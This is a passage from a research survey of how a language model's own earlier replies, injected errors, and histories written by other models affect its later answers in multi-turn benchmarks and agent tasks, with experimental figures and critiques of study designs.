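A larger recent experiment builds on a setup that Laban and colleagues introduced in 2025. They split a task that fits in one message into pieces, or *shards*, which the user reveals one at a time. Suppose the walker wants to know how long her last day will take. In the full version, one message says that she has 18 kilometres to cover, walks at 4 kilometres an hour and will stop for an hour for lunch. In the sharded version, the first message only asks how long the day will take, and each later message adds a fact. A model that guesses "about seven hours" after the first message still has that guess in its context when the user gives the last fact.

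*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* applies this setup to 627 tasks of six kinds, including function calls, code, database queries and maths problems. All five models tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) scored lower on the sharded version, by .137 to .224 on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss isn't the gap between prepared and model-generated histories, because sharding also forces a model to collect facts from several messages, which could be difficult even if its earlier replies did no harm.

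To isolate the effect of the model's own replies, the researchers took 2,973 finished sharded conversations and replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027 with a 95% confidence interval from .013 to .041. The new history is prefilled, but it isn't a gold history because it contains no answers. The experiment therefore compares the model's own replies with placeholders, and a history of good replies might have helped more than either.

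The average change is small, but results differ widely between tasks and models. Function-calling scores rose by .223 and improved for all five models, whereas code scores fell by .133. Four of the models gained overall, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149. On pass-or-fail tasks, giving models their own replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points, even though the outcome changed in about a quarter of the conversations. Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation between runs.

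The gain from replacing replies with "Acknowledged" does not appear to come from shortening the history. Models often handle short contexts better, so the researchers tested the effect of length by repeating the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They chose 300 conversations before seeing any results, 10 for each pairing of a model and a task, and 264 were usable. The single word raised the average score by .069 and the repeated word by .068.

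These gains are larger than .027, but they come from a much smaller sample, and the confidence interval for the first runs from .024 to .115. The gains are nearly equal, which suggests that the content of the earlier replies did the harm rather than their length. However, the lengths were matched only approximately. The researchers counted words separated by spaces, and a check on Qwen3-14B showed that token counts still differed substantially. A page of one repeated word is also unusual in a conversation and might itself affect a model.

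A second control accounts for luck, since some failures will succeed when rerun even if nothing has changed. The researchers regenerated the last reply in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, using the original history and each of the two replacements. Scores were .358 higher with the single word than with the original history, and .367 higher with the repeated word, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

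Those figures, which come from one model, are so large because the conversations were selected for having gone badly. Luck affects the main average of .027 less, because it covers both successes and failures, and a rerun should raise a score about as often as it lowers one.

The replay leaves out everything that would have happened through the user. A person who received "Acknowledged" four times would probably stop and ask for an answer. In the other direction, a bad guess can lead the user to explain herself more clearly. If she does, the explanation stays in the replayed conversation although the guess that prompted it has gone. In a live conversation the total effect could therefore be larger or smaller than .027. (The researchers also edited one reply at a time to find out which ones had caused a failure.)

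### Deleting the assistant's side of real chats

*Do LLMs Benefit from Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question using 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. It tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. At each turn, the model answered the user's message once with the full history and once with a reduced one. One reduced version replaced every assistant reply with a placeholder, and another replaced each reply with a one-sentence summary. GPT-5 judged which answer was better and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with more than 90%.

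In the main experiment, the assistant replies came from the dataset, where users had been talking to GPT-4 or other leading models of the time, so the histories were prefilled for all four tested models. Summaries worked about as well as the full replies on quality for three of the models and on staying on topic for all four. Placeholders worked about as well as the full replies on quality for only one model. "About as well" was a generous standard that allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals.

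In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which had done better with the full history than with placeholders when the replies came from the dataset, now did better with placeholders. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the full history.

This reversal is indirect evidence of a gap between prefilled and model-generated histories. The placeholder prompt is the same in both experiments because it contains the user's messages and none of the assistant's replies, so only the full history changed. The reversal probably happened because the two models gave worse answers after their own replies than after the better replies in the dataset.

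But two other things also changed. In the main experiment, the judge saw one shared conversation, while in the appendix it saw a separate conversation for each answer, which may have changed its standards. The user's messages were also written in response to the original replies. For example, "The second one is not working" referred to the second item in a reply that the tested model had never given. About a third of the messages referred back to the earlier conversation without saying what to do differently, and some of these would have made little sense after a different reply. As with the invalid questions in QuAC, these mismatches would make a model's own replies look less useful than they are.

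The placeholder version also came with a system instruction that explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest message. Part of any improvement could come from this instruction.

Huang and colleagues also looked at how a model's earlier replies harm its later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wrote, "use t-SNE instead." The model switched methods but kept a setting that only suited the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. The researchers call this *context pollution*. An annotator model found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2.

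To test whether any long text would have the same effect, they took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The annotator no longer found pollution in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the annotator was looking for content carried over from the earlier replies, which had been removed. The test shows that the original mistakes came from those replies, but the new answers could have had other faults.

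Deleting the models' replies recovered part of the accuracy lost to sharding on 103 maths problems whose answers a program can check. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested different models on the same kind of problem and found at most a small effect. The benefit of deleting replies evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

### Swapping in a stronger model's replies

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, studied longer factual answers. They wrote 801 sequences of two to five questions about medicine, finance and law, in which the early questions lead up to a final one that also makes sense alone. Each of twelve models answered every sequence with its own replies in the history, and separately answered the final question without history.

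The researchers scored the last answer with a factual F1, which combines the share of its statements that the reference answer supports with the share of reference facts it includes. This score fell for eleven of the twelve models, including from 28.8 to 27.6 for GPT-4o and from 23.8 to 19.4 for DeepSeek-V3. A separate score for statements that contradict the reference also got worse for eleven models.

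Some of the fall in factual F1 reflects longer answers, not more mistakes. Nine of the models covered more of the reference facts in conversation than alone, but they also added a larger share of statements that the reference didn't support. A true statement missing from the reference counts against the model just as an irrelevant one does. This can't explain the rise in contradictions, though contradictions started from a low level. GPT-4o's contradiction score rose from 2.3 to 2.5.

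Chen and colleagues attribute the factual decline to the models' own replies, which they describe as noise. They argue that the decline didn't grow steadily with the number of turns, so the length of the conversation doesn't seem to be the cause. They also found that factual scores rose and contradictions fell when they gave weaker models the conversation GPT-4o had produced and asked the same last question.

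This experiment is the closest of the recent ones to the old comparison of gold and predicted answers, and its result agrees with that comparison. But it doesn't isolate the effect of factual errors. GPT-4o used far fewer words per correct fact than most of the other models, so the new history was also shorter and written in a different style, and any of these differences could have helped.

Telling one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to rely mainly on its own knowledge had a similar effect. Its factual score in conversation rose from 21.2 to 23.1, which recovered about two-thirds of what it had lost compared with answering alone. Its contradiction score got slightly worse, from 4.25 to 4.34. At least part of the decline in factual score therefore comes from how the model uses the history, because the instruction didn't change what it knows.

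### Which tasks have a large gap?

The table below shows the measured effects on a common scale of 0 to 100 points. A minus sign means the model did worse with its own replies than with the alternative.

| Task | Alternative to the model's own replies | Effect of its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, CoQA | Human answers | −4.4 |
| Questions about a text, QuAC | Human answers | −6.5 to −15.3, depending on the system |
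| Six kinds of sharded task, on average | "Acknowledged" | −2.7 |
| Sharded function calls | "Acknowledged" | −22.3 |
| Sharded code | "Acknowledged" | +13.3 |

The rows measure different things, so the sizes of the score changes are only roughly comparable. In the first two rows, the alternative to the model's own replies gives the system correct information that it may not have found itself. In the other rows, the alternative only removes the model's earlier work. It is therefore unsurprising that models always score lower with their own replies than with correct answers, but sometimes score higher with their own replies than with no replies.

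The clearest predictor of a large gap is how much the question depends on earlier answers. Mandya and colleagues sorted the questions about children's stories by length, and their figures show a steep pattern:

| Length of the question in tokens | F1 after human answers | F1 after the system's own answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.4 | 38.2 | −25.2 |
| 3–4 | 59.9 | 50.3 | −9.6 |
| 5–6 | 61.0 | 54.9 | −6.1 |
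| 7–9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | −3.7 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 | +0.2 |

A question such as "Where?" means nothing without the previous exchange, while a ten-word question usually states its topic. Some of these groups may be small, but the difference shrinks at every step. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that in real chats, assistant replies helped most when the user was following up on something and made little difference to self-contained new requests, which made up 36% of the messages.

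The effect of receiving its own earlier answers also depended on the kind of answer SDNet had to give. When it had to give a phrase from the text, its score fell by between 4 and 8 points, depending on the type of text. When the right answer was yes or no, the change ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. A system that can no longer follow the conversation can still guess yes or no correctly, but it is much less likely to guess the right phrase.

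Conversation length was a poor predictor of score changes in comparison. On the children's stories, SDNet lost 5.7 points in conversations of fewer than 12 questions and 6.8 in longer ones. Chen and colleagues found no steady trend between two and five turns.

The gap probably also depends on how much better the prepared replies are than the model's own. A weak model should have more to gain from a strong history, which fits the results for the weaker models that received GPT-4o's replies. The appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper supports this less clearly, because the result reversed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B but not for Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four models. Prepared replies can also act as worked examples. Bai and colleagues scored each dialogue in MT-Bench-101 by its worst turn so that a model couldn't raise its score simply by picking up patterns from the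 golden context.

Results on function calls and code show that whether scores rise or fall can depend on what the earlier replies contain. The function-calling tasks require several calls in the last reply, and a model that has already made some of them might leave them out. In coding tasks, an early draft of the program may give the model something sound to extend. Neither explanation has direct support yet. Testing them would require histories that differ only in whether the earlier work is right, which error injection provides.

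## Do a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Models that answer without first reasoning make more mistakes when earlier replies in their context are wrong. In reasoning models, the effect depends on the task. It was small in the strongest models tested on repeated maths problems. Nearly all the evidence comes from *error injection*, in which the evaluator puts a chosen number of wrong assistant replies into the history. A model's own errors differ from injected ones, and models that learned to recover from injected errors did not reliably do better after making their own.

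### Why live runs can't answer the question

If a model writes all its own replies and is less accurate at turn 50 than at turn 1, its earlier errors are only one possible cause. The context has also grown, and many models do worse with a long context whatever it contains.

An evaluator could compare conversations at the same turn, some with an earlier error and some without. These would be about equally long, but those with an earlier error may be harder. Suppose the model gets 2% of replies wrong in the easy half of the conversations and 20% wrong in the hard half, and that no reply influences the next. Ten out of eleven conversations with an error at turn 1 are then hard ones. The error rate at turn 2 is 18% in conversations that began with an error and 10% in the others, although the first error did not cause the second.

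*A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (Ding, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), an early study, shows how large such a correlation can be. The researchers took 100,000 Python files from public projects, cut each one off at the start of a function and had CodeGen models complete the function. A checking program then looked for mistakes in both the original code and the completion. When the original code used an undefined name, a model with 2 billion parameters made the same type of mistake in 26% of its completions, nearly eight times as often as it did otherwise. For one rarer mistake, a text template with no placeholders, the ratio was over 200.

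Ding and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the mistakes through *in-context learning*, the ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. This may be right, but they compared different files and never corrected a mistake to see whether the completion improved. Code with undefined names may come from unfinished or unusual projects, where any completion is more likely to go wrong. Undefined names in the prompt also can't be the main cause of undefined names in the completions, since about three-quarters of the completions with this mistake followed code without it.

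### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided both problems by writing the history themselves. They also chose a simple task that requires no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and 57.

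The researchers score each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model had replied 60 instead of 57 and the next word was worth 5, then 65 would count as correct. A fall in this score therefore means that the model is making new mistakes rather than carrying an old one forward.

The models first wrote their own replies, with no reasoning allowed. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also kept declining. Because each history contained the model's own replies, the decline could have come from the growing context or from the earlier mistakes.

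To separate the effect of errors from the effect of length, the researchers replaced the assistant's side of the conversation with totals of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of errors in a history therefore didn't depend on how hard the task was for the model. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. The full effect of length could be larger than this drop, because the correct totals also serve as worked examples. Any further decline as the share of errors rises comes from the errors.

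The researchers found both effects. After a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. When the history contained errors, accuracy fell, including in the three very large models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it and in-context learning both come from producing the most likely continuation of the context, which is likely to be another wrong total when the context is full of wrong totals. Larger models are better at producing the likely continuation.

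The toy model of compounding errors used an invented coefficient of one half for how strongly past errors raise the error rate. This experiment measures the actual effect for one task. To predict a live conversation, though, an evaluator needs the model's accuracy when the history contains errors at the model's own rate, which may be a few per cent. The results for mostly wrong histories are less relevant because a good model would rarely produce such a history on this task.

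### Does reasoning remove the effect?

When Qwen3 models were set to reason before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the reasoning from past turns was no longer in the context. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

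That last observation limits how far the result extends. A model can ignore its earlier totals here because it can recompute the sum from the user's messages and the dictionary. In the e-reader item from MultiChallenge, the model has to rely on what the assistant said earlier.

Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, did worse as the number of errors in the history rose, even when asked to think step by step. This version of the experiment was harder to set up because the models stopped showing their working if the history contained answers without it, so the researchers had to include working for every past turn. Changing only the final number would have made the working contradict the answer, and the model's reaction to the contradiction might have affected the result. The researchers instead used a program to generate faulty working, but an error could then be in either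 the lookup or the addition, and they considered the experiment too hard to control properly.

Telling the models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. It made almost no difference to Qwen3 with reasoning, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped considerably. This removes old errors but also shortens the context, so it is unclear which of the two changes helped.

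### How general is self-conditioning?

Sinha and colleagues found that the models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, and they trace the difficulty of the running sum to keeping track of a total while doing both. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 models on a counter that goes up by one each time, and the models tracked it reliably. The paper attributes this to adding one being much easier than a lookup followed by a two-digit addition. Self-conditioning requires a first mistake, so how much it matters in practice depends on how often the task produces one.

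Long runs that succeed also don't show what a model does after a mistake. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a model carry out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a short fingerprint of a file, over 196 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that errors must accumulate over long tasks, but it shows only that a system can keep its error rate very low with the help of repeated attempts at the arithmetic.

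To see whether self-conditioning happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs that another group had annotated. The runs came from three benchmarks for *agents*, which are models that act through software over many steps. They looked for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it failed, and estimated how many of the failures resembled self-conditioning:

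| Benchmark | Task | Failures resembling self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a simulated home | About 48% |
| WebShop | Finding products in an online shop | About 33% |
| GAIA | Questions that require research and tools | About 20% |

This evidence comes from reading annotations, not from an experiment. An agent that keeps rewording the same useless search may be influenced by its earlier searches, or it may be unable to find a better approach, in which case it would have failed with a clean history too. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such tasks are correct, and give this as a reason for using an artificial task.

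### When the user asks the same question again

Another set of experiments, reported in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), found large effects in a model that was reasoning. The researchers gave models a problem followed by a wrong assistant reply, then had the user ask again for a solution to the same problem without saying that anything was wrong. In some versions the wrong reply appeared several times.

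For coding and spatial reasoning, the wrong reply was usually the mistake that the tested model made most often when it tried the problem several times. (When a model always solved a spatial problem, the researchers used a random number from 0 to 100.) In coding, accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five wrong replies. Each model faced 50 problems that it had failed on its first try, so these were problems near the limit of its ability. In spatial reasoning, with 43 questions about the geometry of common shapes, two wrong replies lowered accuracy by an average of 37%. This second figure is relative to each model's original score. In percentage points the average fall was about 20, and it varied greatly between models:

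| Model | Accuracy without earlier replies | Accuracy after two wrong replies | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | −29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | −26.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | −5.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, but it lost almost as much as GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. So reasoning doesn't always protect a model as it protected Qwen3 in the running sum. However, the researchers limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and it might have caught more of the mistakes with a higher limit.

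Repeating a wrong answer more times lowered accuracy further. Nam and colleagues tested three small open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using a randomly chosen wrong option as the earlier answer. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell from 65% to 59% after one wrong reply and to 49% after five. Gemma 2 2B's average fell from 41% to 24% and then to 16%.

When the models answered incorrectly, they were mostly repeating the wrong answer planted in the conversation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, between 65% and 94% of incorrect answers matched the planted one after five wrong replies, depending on the model. After ten, the share was at least 75% for every model. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. The researchers had picked the planted answer at random, so it wasn't necessarily one the model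 would otherwise have been likely to choose.

The models also gave more uniform answers after seeing correct replies. A prefilled history with good answers could therefore raise a score by the same mechanism, at least when the scored turn repeats an earlier question.

### Does the task explain the disagreement?

Wrong replies could do more harm in the pigeonholing experiments than in the running sum, for either of two reasons. In the pigeonholing experiments, the user repeats a question, so the model's earlier reply is a candidate answer that it can copy. The model might also take the repeated question as a request to confirm that answer, since the user hasn't complained. In the running sum, every turn has a new answer, so copying an earlier total almost never gives the right reply, and a reasoning model can work out the sum without using it.

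Evidence that this difference matters comes from Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, who gave reasoning models problems together with one or two failed attempts at the same problem. The attempts came from open models and appeared as drafts for the model to consider. The instructions told the model to verify each draft before writing a new solution, so it had no reason to think that the user wanted the old answer confirmed. On 60 problems from four sets of maths competition questions, with 16 attempts at each problem, the average scores of six of the models were as follows (each set has equal weight):

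| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 22.8% |

The two Qwen3 models lost about 15 points after one wrong draft, although models from the same family were unaffected by wrong totals in the running sum. The task therefore probably explains much of the disagreement. The comparison is imperfect because competition problems are far harder than addition, and a draft contains a whole line of argument, while a total is a single number. A researcher could use the same problems and models and vary only whether the last question is new or repeated.

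A repeated question doesn't always lead to a large drop, either. After five wrong replies in the experiments by Nam and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost 26 points on GPQA Diamond but only 2 on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark. In the table above, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 2 points and GPT-5 about 3.

The failed drafts affected the models' new solutions in ways beyond supplying a wrong answer to copy, so an evaluator who counts only repeated answers would miss part of the effect. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so researchers can measure how similar two solutions are in structure. The models' new solutions resembled the failed draft more closely than solutions written without a draft did. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't bring most scores back to normal. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly even when it had correctly judged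 the draft to be wrong before starting again.

### Agents whose mistakes have consequences

No one seems to have published a repetition of the running sum or pigeonholing experiments on the leading models of late 2026. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on recent models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the main experiment. They point out that previous work on self-conditioning injected errors that existed only in the transcript. When an agent enters a wrong value in a database, the mistake is in both the transcript and the database.

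In one of their tasks, agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers stopped other models' runs at 319 points where the agent had already entered a wrong value. They then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over and measured what share of the next few unfinished squares ended up correct. With the original history, 50% were correct. When the researchers rewrote the mistake in the transcript as a correct entry but left the wrong value in the grid, the share fell to 44%. When they kept the mistake and added a note that pointed it out and gave the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

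If self-conditioning were the only effect, the agents should have done better after the rewriting, because the history then contained one fewer error. They did worse, apparently in part because the cleaned transcript wrongly indicated that a square needed no more work. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the loss was on other squares, and the researchers don't know why. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, which may have affected the size of the differences.

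A second experiment confirmed that a history's effect depends on whether it is true. After the agent wrote to a database, the researchers varied both the confirmation message and whether the change was actually made. A message reporting success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change had been made. An evaluator who corrects the errors in an agent's prefilled transcript therefore also has to correct their consequences. Otherwise, a low score may mean that the transcript misled the model, which is a different problem from self-conditioning.

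Errors that an agent has already noticed and fixed may even help it recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76% of the later errors that were of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% of those that were of a different type. Agents could be learning from their earlier recovery, but some types of error are also easier to fix than others, and an agent that makes an easy type of error twice will tend to recover both times. The same problem makes it hard to tell from live runs whether one mistake leads to another.

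### How injected errors differ from a model's own

An evaluator can inject an error anywhere, including on a question the model would almost always get right, whereas the model's own errors are concentrated on questions that are hard for it. The model has a good chance of detecting an injected error on an easy question, because it can readily work out the correct answer. It may not detect its own error, because whatever led it to the wrong answer is still present when it rechecks its answer.

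Injecting a history that contains errors can make a model look either more or less robust than it would be in use. It can look less robust because the injected history could contain many more errors than the model would ever make, and because a model that misses a hard question on its own may still do well on an unrelated easy one.

The experiments differ in how closely their errors match the model's own. Sinha and colleagues chose the error rate without regard to which sums the model would get wrong. Nam and colleagues mostly used the model's own common mistakes for coding and spatial reasoning, but they used random options for the multiple-choice tests. Even a mistake the model often makes is artificial when it appears in every copy of the problem, because the model would have answered correctly on many attempts. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes how small agents repeat actions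 whose failure is visible in their context. It connects this to an earlier finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to produce it.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of error most directly, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on multiplication problems and small sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next step acknowledged it. Some of these errors came from the program that produced the training errors, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

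| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 on sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 on multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 on multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last row, the model corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the injected ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step in a quarter of cases.

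Wu and colleagues checked, for multiplication, whether the injected errors were the wrong kind. At each point where a model had gone wrong, they drew 10,000 samples from their error program, and these included the exact wrong step at least 95% of the time. The models had therefore trained on errors that looked like their own. The researchers conclude that natural errors depend on their context, and that a model doesn't learn to catch them from similar errors in other places. The models were very small, and the errors were steps within a single solution, not replies in a conversation. Still, the result shows that an injected error can be realistic in form and yet much easier to recognise than a natural one.

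There is less direct evidence about whether a model's own mistakes harm its later replies. Replacing a model's replies with neutral text raised its average score slightly in the sharded tasks, but this removed good replies along with bad ones. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem and then retry it repeatedly, each time with its latest solution in the context. Its accuracy gradually declined over the attempts, so seeing its own work turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. GPT-OSS-20B also had the largest losses after seeing other models' failed drafts, so the two kinds of test agree for this model, but other models may be less affected.

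### Recovery from injected errors doesn't carry over

Nam and colleagues tried to make models more robust by training them with reinforcement learning on prompts that contained wrong answers. On tests with injected assistant errors, this raised accuracy by an average of 43% compared with the same training without errors. For example, after three wrong replies, Gemma 2 2B averaged 63% on three social reasoning benchmarks, up from 25% with ordinary training. The improvement extended to benchmarks the model hadn't trained on. However, Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logical reasoning benchmarks.

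The researchers then tested the same models in live attempts, where each model answered a question up to three times with its own previous answers in the context and no feedback from the user. The results after the third attempt were much less impressive:

| Model | GPQA Diamond, ordinary training | GPQA Diamond, training with errors | Social IQA, ordinary training | Social IQA, training with errors |
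|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.9% | 41.9% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.8% | 34.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% | 75.9% |

The only improvement of more than 2 points was Gemma 2 2B's on GPQA Diamond. With another training method, direct preference optimization, Qwen3-4B scored 3.5 points lower on GPQA Diamond when its training included errors.

The live scores all stay level or rise from one attempt to the next, as they would if a question counted as solved once any attempt was correct. So they may not be comparable with the scores after injected errors, which fall as errors are added. The two kinds of training can still be compared with each other, because both use the same measure.

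Nam and colleagues explain the small gains by distinguishing the ability to ignore errors from the ability to solve the problem. Training with injected errors teaches a model to stay as accurate as it would have been without them. But in a live attempt, the model often gives a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and ignoring that answer doesn't help it find the right one. They expect a model's own errors to be especially harmful because it is most inclined to repeat them, although they didn't measure this separately.

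A prefilled test with injected errors can show that a model resists a wrong answer already in the conversation, which is useful to know if users paste in transcripts or switch models partway through a task. A good score doesn't show that the model would recover from its own mistakes. The risk of confusing these two abilities is greatest when developers train and test on the same kind of injected error, because the score may then rise a lot while live conversations hardly improve.

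To test recovery from a mistake, an evaluator can let the model run until it makes one, then continue once from the original transcript and once from a copy with only that reply corrected. The two continuations have the same questions and nearly the same length, and the model really made the error. If the user's later messages or the state of some software depended on the mistake, the evaluator has to change those too. Even then, the corrected reply contains an answer the model didn't find on its own, so a better continuation could come from the added information as well as from the missing error.

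## Does it matter which model wrote the history?

A model's score depends on which model wrote the history. The average effect is usually a few points in dialogue and can exceed ten points in coding agents. Models tend to score higher when they continue a stronger model's history and lower when they continue a weaker one's. It is less clear that authorship itself matters, because stronger models usually write better histories and most of the experiments don't separate authorship from quality.

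### The switch matrix

Companies that run chatbots sometimes change the model mid-conversation, for example after an upgrade or to save money. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how this affects the next reply, using nine models from five developers. One model, the *writer*, produced every assistant reply except the last, which came from the tested model. The researchers ran all 81 pairings, including the nine where a model continued its own history, on 200 conversations from CoQA and 200 from Multi-IF.

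On CoQA, the model that wrote the history answered the first nine questions about a text, and the tested model answered the tenth. On Multi-IF, the history-writing model replied to the first two messages, and the tested model replied to the third. The user's messages came from a fixed script.

In the resulting *switch matrix*, each row has one writer and each column one tested model. A row works like a small prefilled benchmark, because all nine models continue the same histories. The diagonal contains the scores on model-generated histories. For writer A, tested model B and conversation e, let s(A→B, e) be the score of the conversation. Then:

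switch effect of A on B = average over e of [s(A→B, e) − s(B→B, e)]

A negative switch effect means B did worse after A's history than after its own. The switch effect is the gap between the two designs when A's replies are the prepared history. Both scores in the brackets come from the same conversation, so the conversation's difficulty doesn't bias the comparison.

| | CoQA | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
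| Largest loss | −4.5 points, DeepSeek-V3.2 after GPT-5-nano | −7.6 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 after GPT-5-nano |
| Largest gain | +4.2 points, GPT-5-nano after Gemini 3 Flash | +13.1 points, GPT-5-nano after Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Effects significant at the 95% level | 16 of 72 | 18 of 72 |

If it never mattered which model wrote the history, about 4 of the 72 effects would be significant by chance, so some of the significant effects are almost certainly real. But the effects aren't independent, because all eight for a tested model are calculated by subtracting the same scores, those from the run on its own history. If the model happened to do badly in that run, all eight would look too favourable. On Multi-IF, 13 of the 18 significant effects are gains by two models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

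Running each model on its own history a second time would have shown how much the baseline varies by chance. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) included this kind of control in a study of coding agents. Gonuguntla copied partly finished runs and let either the same model or a different one continue each copy. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, one small Qwen model departed from its original run in more than 90% of the copies, and another did so in about half. Switching models early in a run had an effect beyond this noise, since the next action differed in about three-quarters of cases, compared with 35% and 6% when the same model continued.

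Khraishi and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 where they could, but they report no such repeat runs. Their confidence intervals account for noise in each effect separately, but not for the baseline the effects share, which matters when we count how many are significant.

### Do some writers help everyone?

Khraishi and colleagues found that they could predict most switch effects without considering the particular pair of models. They fitted the formula

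switch effect of A on B ≈ μ + influence of A + susceptibility of B

where μ is the average effect. Influence is positive if A's histories tend to help other models, and susceptibility is positive if B tends to do better after other models' histories than after its own. The formula accounted for 70% of the variance in effects left out of the fit on CoQA, and 74% on Multi-IF. For DeepSeek-V3.2 after GPT-5-nano on CoQA, for example, it gives −3.3 points, compared with the measured −4.5.

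The effect of a model's histories on other models' scores seems to depend largely on how good the model is. On CoQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with its own histories, and those histories raised the other eight models' scores by about 1.5 points on average. GPT-5-nano scored lowest with its own, and its histories lowered the other models' scores by about 1 point on average. A model's effect on others was moderately correlated across the two benchmarks, at about 0.6.

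The correlation for susceptibility was only about 0.2, so a model that is sensitive to other models' histories on one task may not be on another. Susceptibility is also harder to interpret, because every effect is measured relative to the model's score on its own history. A model that writes poor histories will appear to benefit from other models' histories, even if it responds to good and bad histories exactly as other models do.

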